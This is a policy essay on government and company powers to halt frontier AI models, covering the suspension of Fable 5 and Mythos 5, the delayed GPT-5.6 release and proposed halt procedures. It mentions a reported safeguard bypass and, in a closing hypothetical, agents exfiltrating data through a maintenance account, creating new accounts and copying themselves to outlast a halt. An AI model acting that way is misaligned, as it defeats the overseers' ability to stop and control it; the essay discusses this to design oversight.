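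To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Serving even one foreign national could have breached the order, so Anthropic suspended access for all users.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about citizenship. With that information, the company might be able to cut off only foreigners if the government issued the same order again. Who loses access under such an order therefore depends partly on a company's customer records.

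### The bypass and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used this method to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main objection was that suspending Fable 5 removed very little danger. The company tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing every model with one narrow bypass would stop nearly every frontier release. Testers, including some from the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a bypass that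 broadly unlocked its hacking abilities.

The comparison with weaker models is a strong point, though it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. A halt is justified only if it lowers the risk, and an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model for the same task. But officials also had to consider whether the safeguards might fail in other ways. One narrow bypass is some evidence that there are wider ones, and Anthropic itself calls the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better at hacking than almost any human expert. These concerns would more easily justify a few days of urgent testing than a suspension of nearly three weeks.

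Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026), and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers from this centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

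On the published evidence, the halt looks wrongful, or at least much longer than was justified. A government assessment could change that judgment, but the government hasn't published one.

### What the government kept private

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. Nobody had used one before to bar every foreigner from a product.

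The letter cited two legal grounds for the order. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies them as a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Perez describes the order's legal basis as unstated, which is true only of the government's public statements.

The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House. They asked what standard of evidence Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria. A company under a halt order would normally expect it to answer most of these questions.

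In their letter, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the law on emerging technologies requires. Kessler later said that other departments had not conducted a review, and that "is informed" letters don't need one. This answer defends the use of a private letter, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

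The scope of the order didn't fit the evidence well either. The Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were meant to have fewer safeguards. A bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Officials could have told Anthropic to block the technique within a few days and threatened to suspend Fable 5 if the company didn't.

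### A lawsuit that ended too soon

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the legal challenge came from Legion, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. In its complaint of 23 June, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

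Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before any judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Even the unusually quick injunction that offshore drillers' suppliers won in *Hornbeck* took 15 days. Legion could sue, but the order had its effect before a court could act, so the lawsuit does not fully answer the Cato Institute's complaint that a president can remove a model without facing an appeal. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

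HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in Anthropic's position consider negotiating too, because it may be faster. The advice is reasonable for each company, but if they all follow it, courts will never decide how far the power extends.

### The terms of Anthropic's return

Commerce didn't publish a condition for restarting the service. In practice, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. This kind of staged return based on evidence was probably the best part of the episode, and Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it.

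Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the bypass. It offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing work, and early testing could prevent another sudden suspension. But computing power for government research has little to do with fixing one fault in Fable 5. Nothing published shows that Commerce demanded the computing power, but a company has reason to offer whatever might please an official who hasn't said in advance what will end a halt.

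### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

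OpenAI agreed to start the release with a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. The company objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

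| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Export-control law, in a new and disputed use | No order; voluntary agreements on testing |
| Trigger | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Standard of proof | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | Everyone except approved partners |
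| Review | A customer's lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | None |
| Condition for restart | Unpublished; in practice a new safeguard, tests and promises | Unpublished; in practice government approval |
| Time without public access | 19 days | 13 days after the limited launch |

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April had a similar effect. A company's choice, a request and an order can therefore look much the same to customers, but they differ in who has to justify the restriction and who can end it.

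OpenAI's case also offers some evidence that government review can be useful. After the release, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, but he had criticised the process two weeks earlier.

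### How a request can work as an order

Unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* say Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. In Axios's milder account, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested and approved the model. The difference may not have mattered much, because Altman had just seen Anthropic's models suspended.

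Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week delay would cost a developer $200 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $1 billion. A developer that cares only about money will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 20% chance of a forced withdrawal. The official doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, or even state the threat.

The threat can work even if the withdrawal would be unlawful, because the company loses its customers long before it wins in court. It is especially effective against a company about to sell shares, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to do so weeks before Lutnick's letter.

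A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because the company appears to have made its own decision. American courts do sometimes consider whether officials coerced such a decision. In 2024, the Supreme Court sided with the National Rifle Association, which claimed that a New York official had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Court held that officials can't use threats to suppress views they dislike. That ruling would help a developer if officials objected to a model's political opinions, but probably not if they objected to its hacking ability.

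Government review of frontier models under Executive Order 14,409 was supposed to be voluntary. But when the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If companies that skip a voluntary review risk losing their right to serve foreigners, they face something close to a licensing system, but without the published criteria and deadlines.

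### Speed, secrecy and political power

The best defence of the government is that it had to act quickly. If the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, attackers could have done serious damage while officials wrote a rule and invited comments. Secrecy also has a purpose, because a detailed public explanation might teach people how to get around the safeguards. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record supports some concern about foreign intelligence services using these models. The suspension was also temporary, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

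These arguments justify an emergency order better than they justify what followed. Officials could have kept the technique secret and still said publicly what kind of capability worried them and what Anthropic had to fix. The need for speed also weakened with each day the models were offline.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warns that unexplained orders will make companies delay useful models, since any model will have flaws that need fixing. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access departs from the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

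Sacks had helped to delay the alternative, though. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Trump postponed an earlier version of the executive order in May after Sacks phoned him. They warned that without a settled process, officials would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, but the government still hadn't published the procedures for reviewing models by the end of that month, so it faced an emergency without a settled process, much as they had feared.

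Some people suspected a political motive. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company and the government were in court over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the suspension is evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But the government sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the two differently because of their models or because of the companies themselves.

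### Warnings that it could happen again

At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation would improve national security. Emil Michael of the President's Super Intelligence Force has since also threatened to use export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

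Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, but Perez found in October that Congress still hadn't created any federal system for stopping AI. The pending Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under export controls, removing one of the main legal doubts about the June order. Commerce could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for either bill. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing holding category to publish a control based on the technical features of the models that concern it, so developers would know what worries the government.

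## Who should hold the power to halt, and how a halt should end

Even if the Commerce Department published its criteria, it would still decide alone when to stop a model and when to let it return. Stopping a dangerous run requires speed and detailed knowledge, while restarting it requires patience and someone with no stake in the decision to judge the evidence.

### Six candidates

Anyone with the power to halt a run should know enough about it to recognise danger, be independent of the people who would profit from the decision, and be able to act before the harm happens. Accountability means somebody can punish or replace them for deciding badly, and review means somebody can overturn the decision while it still matters.

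| | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officer | Best | Weak, because the company pays them | Minutes | To the board and shareholders | Little from outside |
| Outside evaluator | Good, with full access | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss them | Hours | Weak, unless a contract or law sets duties | Public reports, if the contract allows them |
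| Independent agency | Fair, better with inspectors inside | Good at first, at risk from lobbying | Days | To the legislature | Good, if it has to give reasons |
| President or minister | Good on foreign threats, poor on training runs | Free of the developer but not of politics | Hours | To voters or parliament | Poor if the order is secret |
| Court | Only what the parties present | Best | Days to months | Weak by design | Good, through appeals |
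| Legislature | General | Open to lobbying | Months or years | To voters | Constitutional limits only |

Only a company officer can stop a run within minutes, so every other arrangement depends on having an officer who can do so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Amodei's own company is winning that race. This is a good reason not to let company leaders decide alone that risky work may continue, but no reason to take away their power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the right arrangement to a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

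An embedded evaluator can know nearly as much as an officer without having a stake in the result, if the developer grants real access. Zvi thinks developers have fallen short of their promises of access, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. Meta has already given outsiders some binding power by promising to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though it can reject the board's advice on general policy. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Nossel draws on her experience on that board to assess what AI oversight would require. A developer could plausibly grant an evaluator the same kind of power over a single run, but probably not over its whole research programme.

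An agency has some technical knowledge and public authority, and it can keep staff inside the companies it supervises, as bank regulators do. It would also have few companies to watch. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private assessment industry.

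Presidents and ministers see intelligence about foreign threats that nobody else in the table sees, and they can act within hours, as the June directive showed. Their weakness is that their decisions are hard to review, since outsiders can't hold officials to rules that only the officials have read. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found that many details of the new American process were still confidential in August. By mid-October the administration still hadn't released its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

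Judges are the most independent of the six, but they know only what the parties tell them and must wait for someone to sue, so they are better at reviewing a halt than ordering one. Legislators are slower still. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Legislators can't monitor a training run, but they can set triggers for a halt in advance, fund an agency and decide on any permanent measures.

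A reasonable division of power would let officers and evaluators stop a run at once, give an agency a few weeks to investigate, and require a judge's approval for any longer halt. Presidents would keep a role in responding to foreign threats, under the same time limits.

### How other fields stop dangerous work

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the planes keep flying but told airlines to give pilots instructions for this emergency. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

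A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. For two days, regulators had much the same evidence, but China stopped the planes until someone could explain the similarity between the crashes, while the FAA required evidence of a connection before it would ground them.

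The American order had no end date. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and repeatedly expected the plane to return to service sooner than it did. In December 2019, FAA head Steve Dickson told the company that its schedule wasn't realistic. The FAA published its proposed fix for comment in August 2020, Dickson flew the plane himself in September, and he ended the grounding on 18 November, after 20 months. Airlines still had to install the software, change some wiring, retrain pilots and test each plane before it carried passengers.

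The way the FAA returned the 737 MAX to service is a better model for AI than the way it grounded the plane. The FAA listed what had to change, let outsiders criticise the list, and required airlines to meet it for each plane. But it grounded the plane too late, after a second crash, even though it already had the authority, the staff and a written estimate of the danger. Creating a power to halt therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

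#### Inspectors, emergency orders and automatic halts

American workplace-safety inspectors can't close a factory, even if they think someone is about to die there. They can warn the workers and ask the employer to fix the problem, but only a federal judge can compel the employer to act. The judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing the employer. But mine inspectors can themselves order everyone out on the spot. A training run in which agents are already attacking someone is more like the mine, because there may be no time to go to a judge. There usually is time if the concern is a gap in the paperwork.

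The workplace law also provides a rare remedy for when the government fails to seek a halt. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court, an endangered worker can ask a judge to order the Secretary to do so. An AI law could give a company like Hugging Face the same right when an agency ignores its warning.

The Clean Air Act takes a middle course, letting officials act quickly but requiring a court's approval for any long extension. If pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger and a lawsuit would be too slow, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order that takes effect immediately. The order expires after 60 days unless the agency sues in that time. If it sues, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

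Sixty days can still be a long time for a business to be shut. In May 2021 the agency used this power to stop a refinery in the US Virgin Islands that had sprayed oil droplets onto nearby homes. The owner never restarted it and filed for bankruptcy in July. The company had other troubles, but a frontier developer with heavy debts might not survive a two-month halt either.

American stock exchanges halt and restart trading under rules set in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day. These rules stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and each time trading restarted without an argument over whether it should.

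A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a pause in stock trading at 5% and a full closure at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices towards the next limit. The market shut early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then dropped the scheme. Developers could react similarly to a capability threshold by hurrying to finish a run before a test. A model's capabilities also take weeks to measure, whereas everyone can see a market price.

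#### The cord and the button

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to report a problem. A team leader comes to help, and if they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of that station, the line stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that nobody may punish the worker for pulling the cord. The cord works because a needless stop does little harm, help arrives at once, and workers use it all the time.

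The authority to stop may be worthless if people aren't in the habit of using it. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. The man died ten days later. AI developers should therefore rehearse halts and protect employees who call them, in addition to writing down who has the power to do so.

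### The proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | What they could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Training, and all copies the developer controls | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody outside the company | Nothing, though testing before release would be compulsory | Company proposal |
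| Perez's two-layer scheme | A public authority with emergency powers | Running systems, including through the cloud services they use | Academic proposal |
| *Who Can Say No?* | A named person inside the company, and later an outside supervisor | Training, release, or agents already running | Academic proposal |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, through a permanent ban | Superintelligence | Unveiled in September 2026, not law |
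| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | A government agency or licensed tester | Training, internal use and release | Outline for a law, not a bill |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, November 2026 | Not specified | Progress past agreed capability levels | Outline for industry standards |

SB 1047 dealt mainly with the ability to halt and would have left the decision to halt mostly with the developer. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" and a written account of when it would do so. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down their customers' runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it selected models by size and cost and could miss smaller dangerous ones.

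The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 was still a bill in October. Perez dislikes the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when legislators also have to decide who may use the switch, what evidence they need, and who answers for a mistake. His scheme begins with a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Officials could also order cloud companies to cut the agent off in an emergency. The second layer prepares for stops that fail, for example by keeping fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Fallbacks would also make wrongful halts less harmful, because a hospital with a working fallback loses less when its model goes offline.

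OpenAI's June blueprint would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models before release. But Khan points out that the center couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. An understaffed center would therefore hardly constrain developers. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before the federal tests existed, there would be a period with no working rules.

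Eight days later, Anthropic gave a different answer, proposing a system modelled on the FAA in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail their tests. Around the same time, Amodei called for mandatory tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

By 30 November Amodei had extended the idea to training and internal use. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes two ways he considered to control the pace of frontier AI development. One would limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. He prefers the other, which would forbid companies from training or deploying models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards. An agency would choose the levels. States could set stricter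 rules, and following the federal ones wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

The same agency could considerably extend Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A law based on his outline would need a limit on extensions, or the agency could turn the waiting period into a ban. Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, perhaps nine months, before companies may use a new model for AI research. They also describe an immediate, temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. Compliance is easy to check, but they see the pause only as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training.

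*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with the limits changing over time. It would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The text isn't a legislative proposal, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it names nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the limits.

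OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model splits a passage into $N$ pieces and gives the whole passage a probability of $P$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = P^{-1/N}$$

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of one in a million, but one splits it into six pieces and the other into three. The first has a perplexity of 10 and the second 100, even though they predicted the passage equally well. A legal limit would therefore need to count the length of a text in the same way for every model. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

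*Who Can Say No?* starts with a much smaller request, that developers publish who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Developers would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. One company could do all this without waiting for its rivals. Publishing this wouldn't by itself stop a run, but it would show which companies have nobody who can stop one.

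Sanders and Casar want to go further than any of these, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress is the right body to consider a permanent ban, since it can repeal one. Enforcing a ban would be difficult, because officials would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

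The prospects for any of these ideas are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who think the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. But The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

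### Capture and political misuse

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he expects models to wait in line for tests while China catches up, and predicts "pure regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies control their regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

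Critics found more evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether it would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. He is probably right about the passage of a law, but an agency will get much less attention in its tenth year than in its first.

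Capture and political misuse would also lead to different mistakes. A captured agency would be more likely to overlook the largest developers' failures than to halt their work, though it might be strict with a newcomer. A vindictive minister would invent a reason to stop a company he disliked. Lifland and colleagues concede that their preferred option, a legal limit on risk, is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because risk assessment is subjective.

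Officials took two models out of service in June without any law designed for it, so refusing to create the power to halt wouldn't remove the danger. It is better to limit the power, and five safeguards come up most often.

Published triggers for a halt make it harder for an official to choose a target first and a reason afterwards. Nobody can list every danger, so the law would also need a general emergency clause. Limiting halts under that clause to three days would make it unattractive as a way to harass developers. An agency should also have to explain why it hasn't halted similar models from other companies, because unequal treatment is the clearest sign of a grudge.

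If officials give written reasons for a halt, a judge can test them. Officials can keep dangerous details in a confidential annex, but the public version should state what triggered the halt, what kind of evidence supports it, which activity must stop and what would end the halt.

An expiry date stops officials from keeping a halt in place by doing nothing, but they can still issue the same order again, as the government did with its drilling halt in the *Hornbeck* dispute. A renewal should therefore require a judge's consent and either new evidence or a fault that remains unfixed.

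Fast appeals matter because most of the damage from a wrongful halt happens early. But a generalist judge would struggle to assess a training run in a week, and judges often defer to the government on national security. A small panel of judges with security clearance and their own technical adviser would help more with the technical assessment than with the deference.

**Compensation** for a mistaken halt makes the officials' error show up in a budget. In American courts, private parties must usually post a bond before a judge grants a preliminary injunction, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrongful. The federal government is exempt. Developers can't rely on the Constitution for payment. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

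The government should pay a developer's direct costs when a judge finds that a halt order had no reasonable basis, but not whenever a halt turns out to have been unnecessary. Even when officials are right to stop runs that have a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 99 of every 100 halts will interrupt a safe run. The money should come from general funds so that the agency doesn't become too timid to act.

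Safeguards can also do harm. Roberts (2026), in *First, Do No Harm*, warns that well-meant procedural requirements can delay government decisions without much improving them. An agency that had to hold a hearing before stopping an escape would act too late. Most of the procedure should therefore come after the halt begins, and it should become stricter the longer the halt lasts.

### One order, from alarm to restart

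Suppose a developer is using 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning when a monitor detects an agent sending data to an outside server. The law in this example is imaginary, but based partly on OpenAI's alert system and the Clean Air Act.

| Time limit | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the alert | The officer on duty | Pause the run unless staff can show that the alert is false |
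| 24 hours | The developer | Give its logs to the agency and the embedded evaluator |
| Day 3 | The agency | Order a halt of up to 14 days, with written reasons, or let the run resume |
| Day 8 | A judge | Decide any appeal that the developer filed by day 5 |
| Day 17 | The agency | Let the order expire, or persuade the judge to extend it by up to 60 days |
| 7 days after the developer submits a safety case | The agency, with the evaluator's advice | Accept it or name a specific gap |
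| 7 days after restart | The developer | Run at a tenth of normal scale before returning to full scale |
| 30 days after full restart | The agency | Publish a report on the halt |

In this case, staff can't explain the traffic, so the duty officer pauses the run. The developer saves a copy of the weights so it can resume later from nearly the same point. This makes a training run much easier to stop safely than a chemical plant. The logs show that the agent used a maintenance account to get around the network controls. On day 3, the agency orders a halt to that run and two others that use the same account system, but lets the developer's other work continue.

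The developer appeals, arguing that the agent sent only harmless test data. On day 8, the judge upholds the halt on the main run, because an agent that can send harmless data might also send copies of its weights. But she cancels the halt on one of the other two runs, because its agents never had access to the account.

The developer submits its safety case on day 10. On day 14, the evaluator finds that agents can still create new accounts, and the agency names this as the gap. The gap is still open on day 17, so the judge extends the order. The developer closes it on day 20. Testers then spend three days trying and failing to break out, and the agency accepts the safety case on day 24. Training resumes at a tenth of normal scale and returns to full scale on day 31.

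If each chip costs $2 an hour, the halt wastes about $145 million in computing power on the main run. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but larger if a rival overtook the developer.

The cost of a wrongful halt grows with its length, so the evidence should have to improve too. Suppose a missed halt would cost $10 billion, a halt would prevent that whole loss if the run were dangerous, and the only cost of stopping is idle chips. The cost-ratio rule then gives these thresholds:

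| Length of halt | Cost of idle chips | Halt if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $14 million | 0.14% |
| 17 days | $82 million | 0.8% |
| 77 days | $370 million | 3.6% |
| 1 year | $1.75 billion | 15% |

Reasonable suspicion is therefore enough for the first few days, but an extension should depend on a gap the agency can identify. The thresholds would be higher if the table included lost business and delayed benefits, and lower for a run that could cause a much larger disaster.

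The law also needs a rule for when the agency misses a deadline. If the developer could then restart, an underfunded agency would approve everything by accident, as Khan fears with OpenAI's blueprint. But if the halt continued until the agency acted, officials could ruin a company by not responding. Letting the developer restart is better on day 3, because nobody has yet established a danger and the duty officer can keep the run paused anyway. Once the agency has ordered a halt, a missed deadline should send the safety case to the judge, who would have two days to decide.

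Outsiders need to witness restarts as well. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its postponed run or will see the day pretraining starts. In the example, the evaluator would record when the chips stopped and restarted, so the developer couldn't quietly continue or announce a halt that never happened.

### Wrongful halts and missed halts

Suppose the outside server belonged to a software supplier and the traffic was a routine update. The halt would then be wrongful. The mistake would show first in the logs, then in a restart that required no new safeguards. If the developer found the explanation on day 2 and the run resumed on day 3, the system would have worked well, at a cost of about $14 million. If the agency knew the explanation but continued the halt until day 17 to avoid embarrassment, the judge should award compensation.

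A safe restart doesn't prove that a halt was wrongful, since the new safeguards may be the reason it was safe, and an agency that finds a dangerous fault may still have acted on a guess. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, admitted their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than by the outcome. They compare officials whom the public judges only by results to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to treat the sickest patients.

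A missed halt can begin with the same alert. This time the agent is copying the developer's files, but a tired engineer mistakes the traffic for a software update and lets the run continue. Three weeks later another company finds the agent on its own servers, as Hugging Face did in July. The agency can then stop the run, but it can't recover whatever the agent has sent elsewhere.

Nobody may ever notice a missed halt if nothing goes wrong. Regulators can look for such cases by asking the embedded evaluator to recheck a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. For example, if staff dismissed 190 alerts in a year and a check of 40 found two real dangers, the 190 probably included about nine or ten real dangers. That would be a reason to lower the trigger or hire more reviewers before an accident happened.

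A halt can also fail after someone orders it, because agents may have copied themselves or kept working through another company's service. Developers can test for this by holding unannounced drills, in which the evaluator picks a running system and times how long staff take to stop every part of it. The first drill will probably go badly, so it is better to hold it while the system is still harmless.
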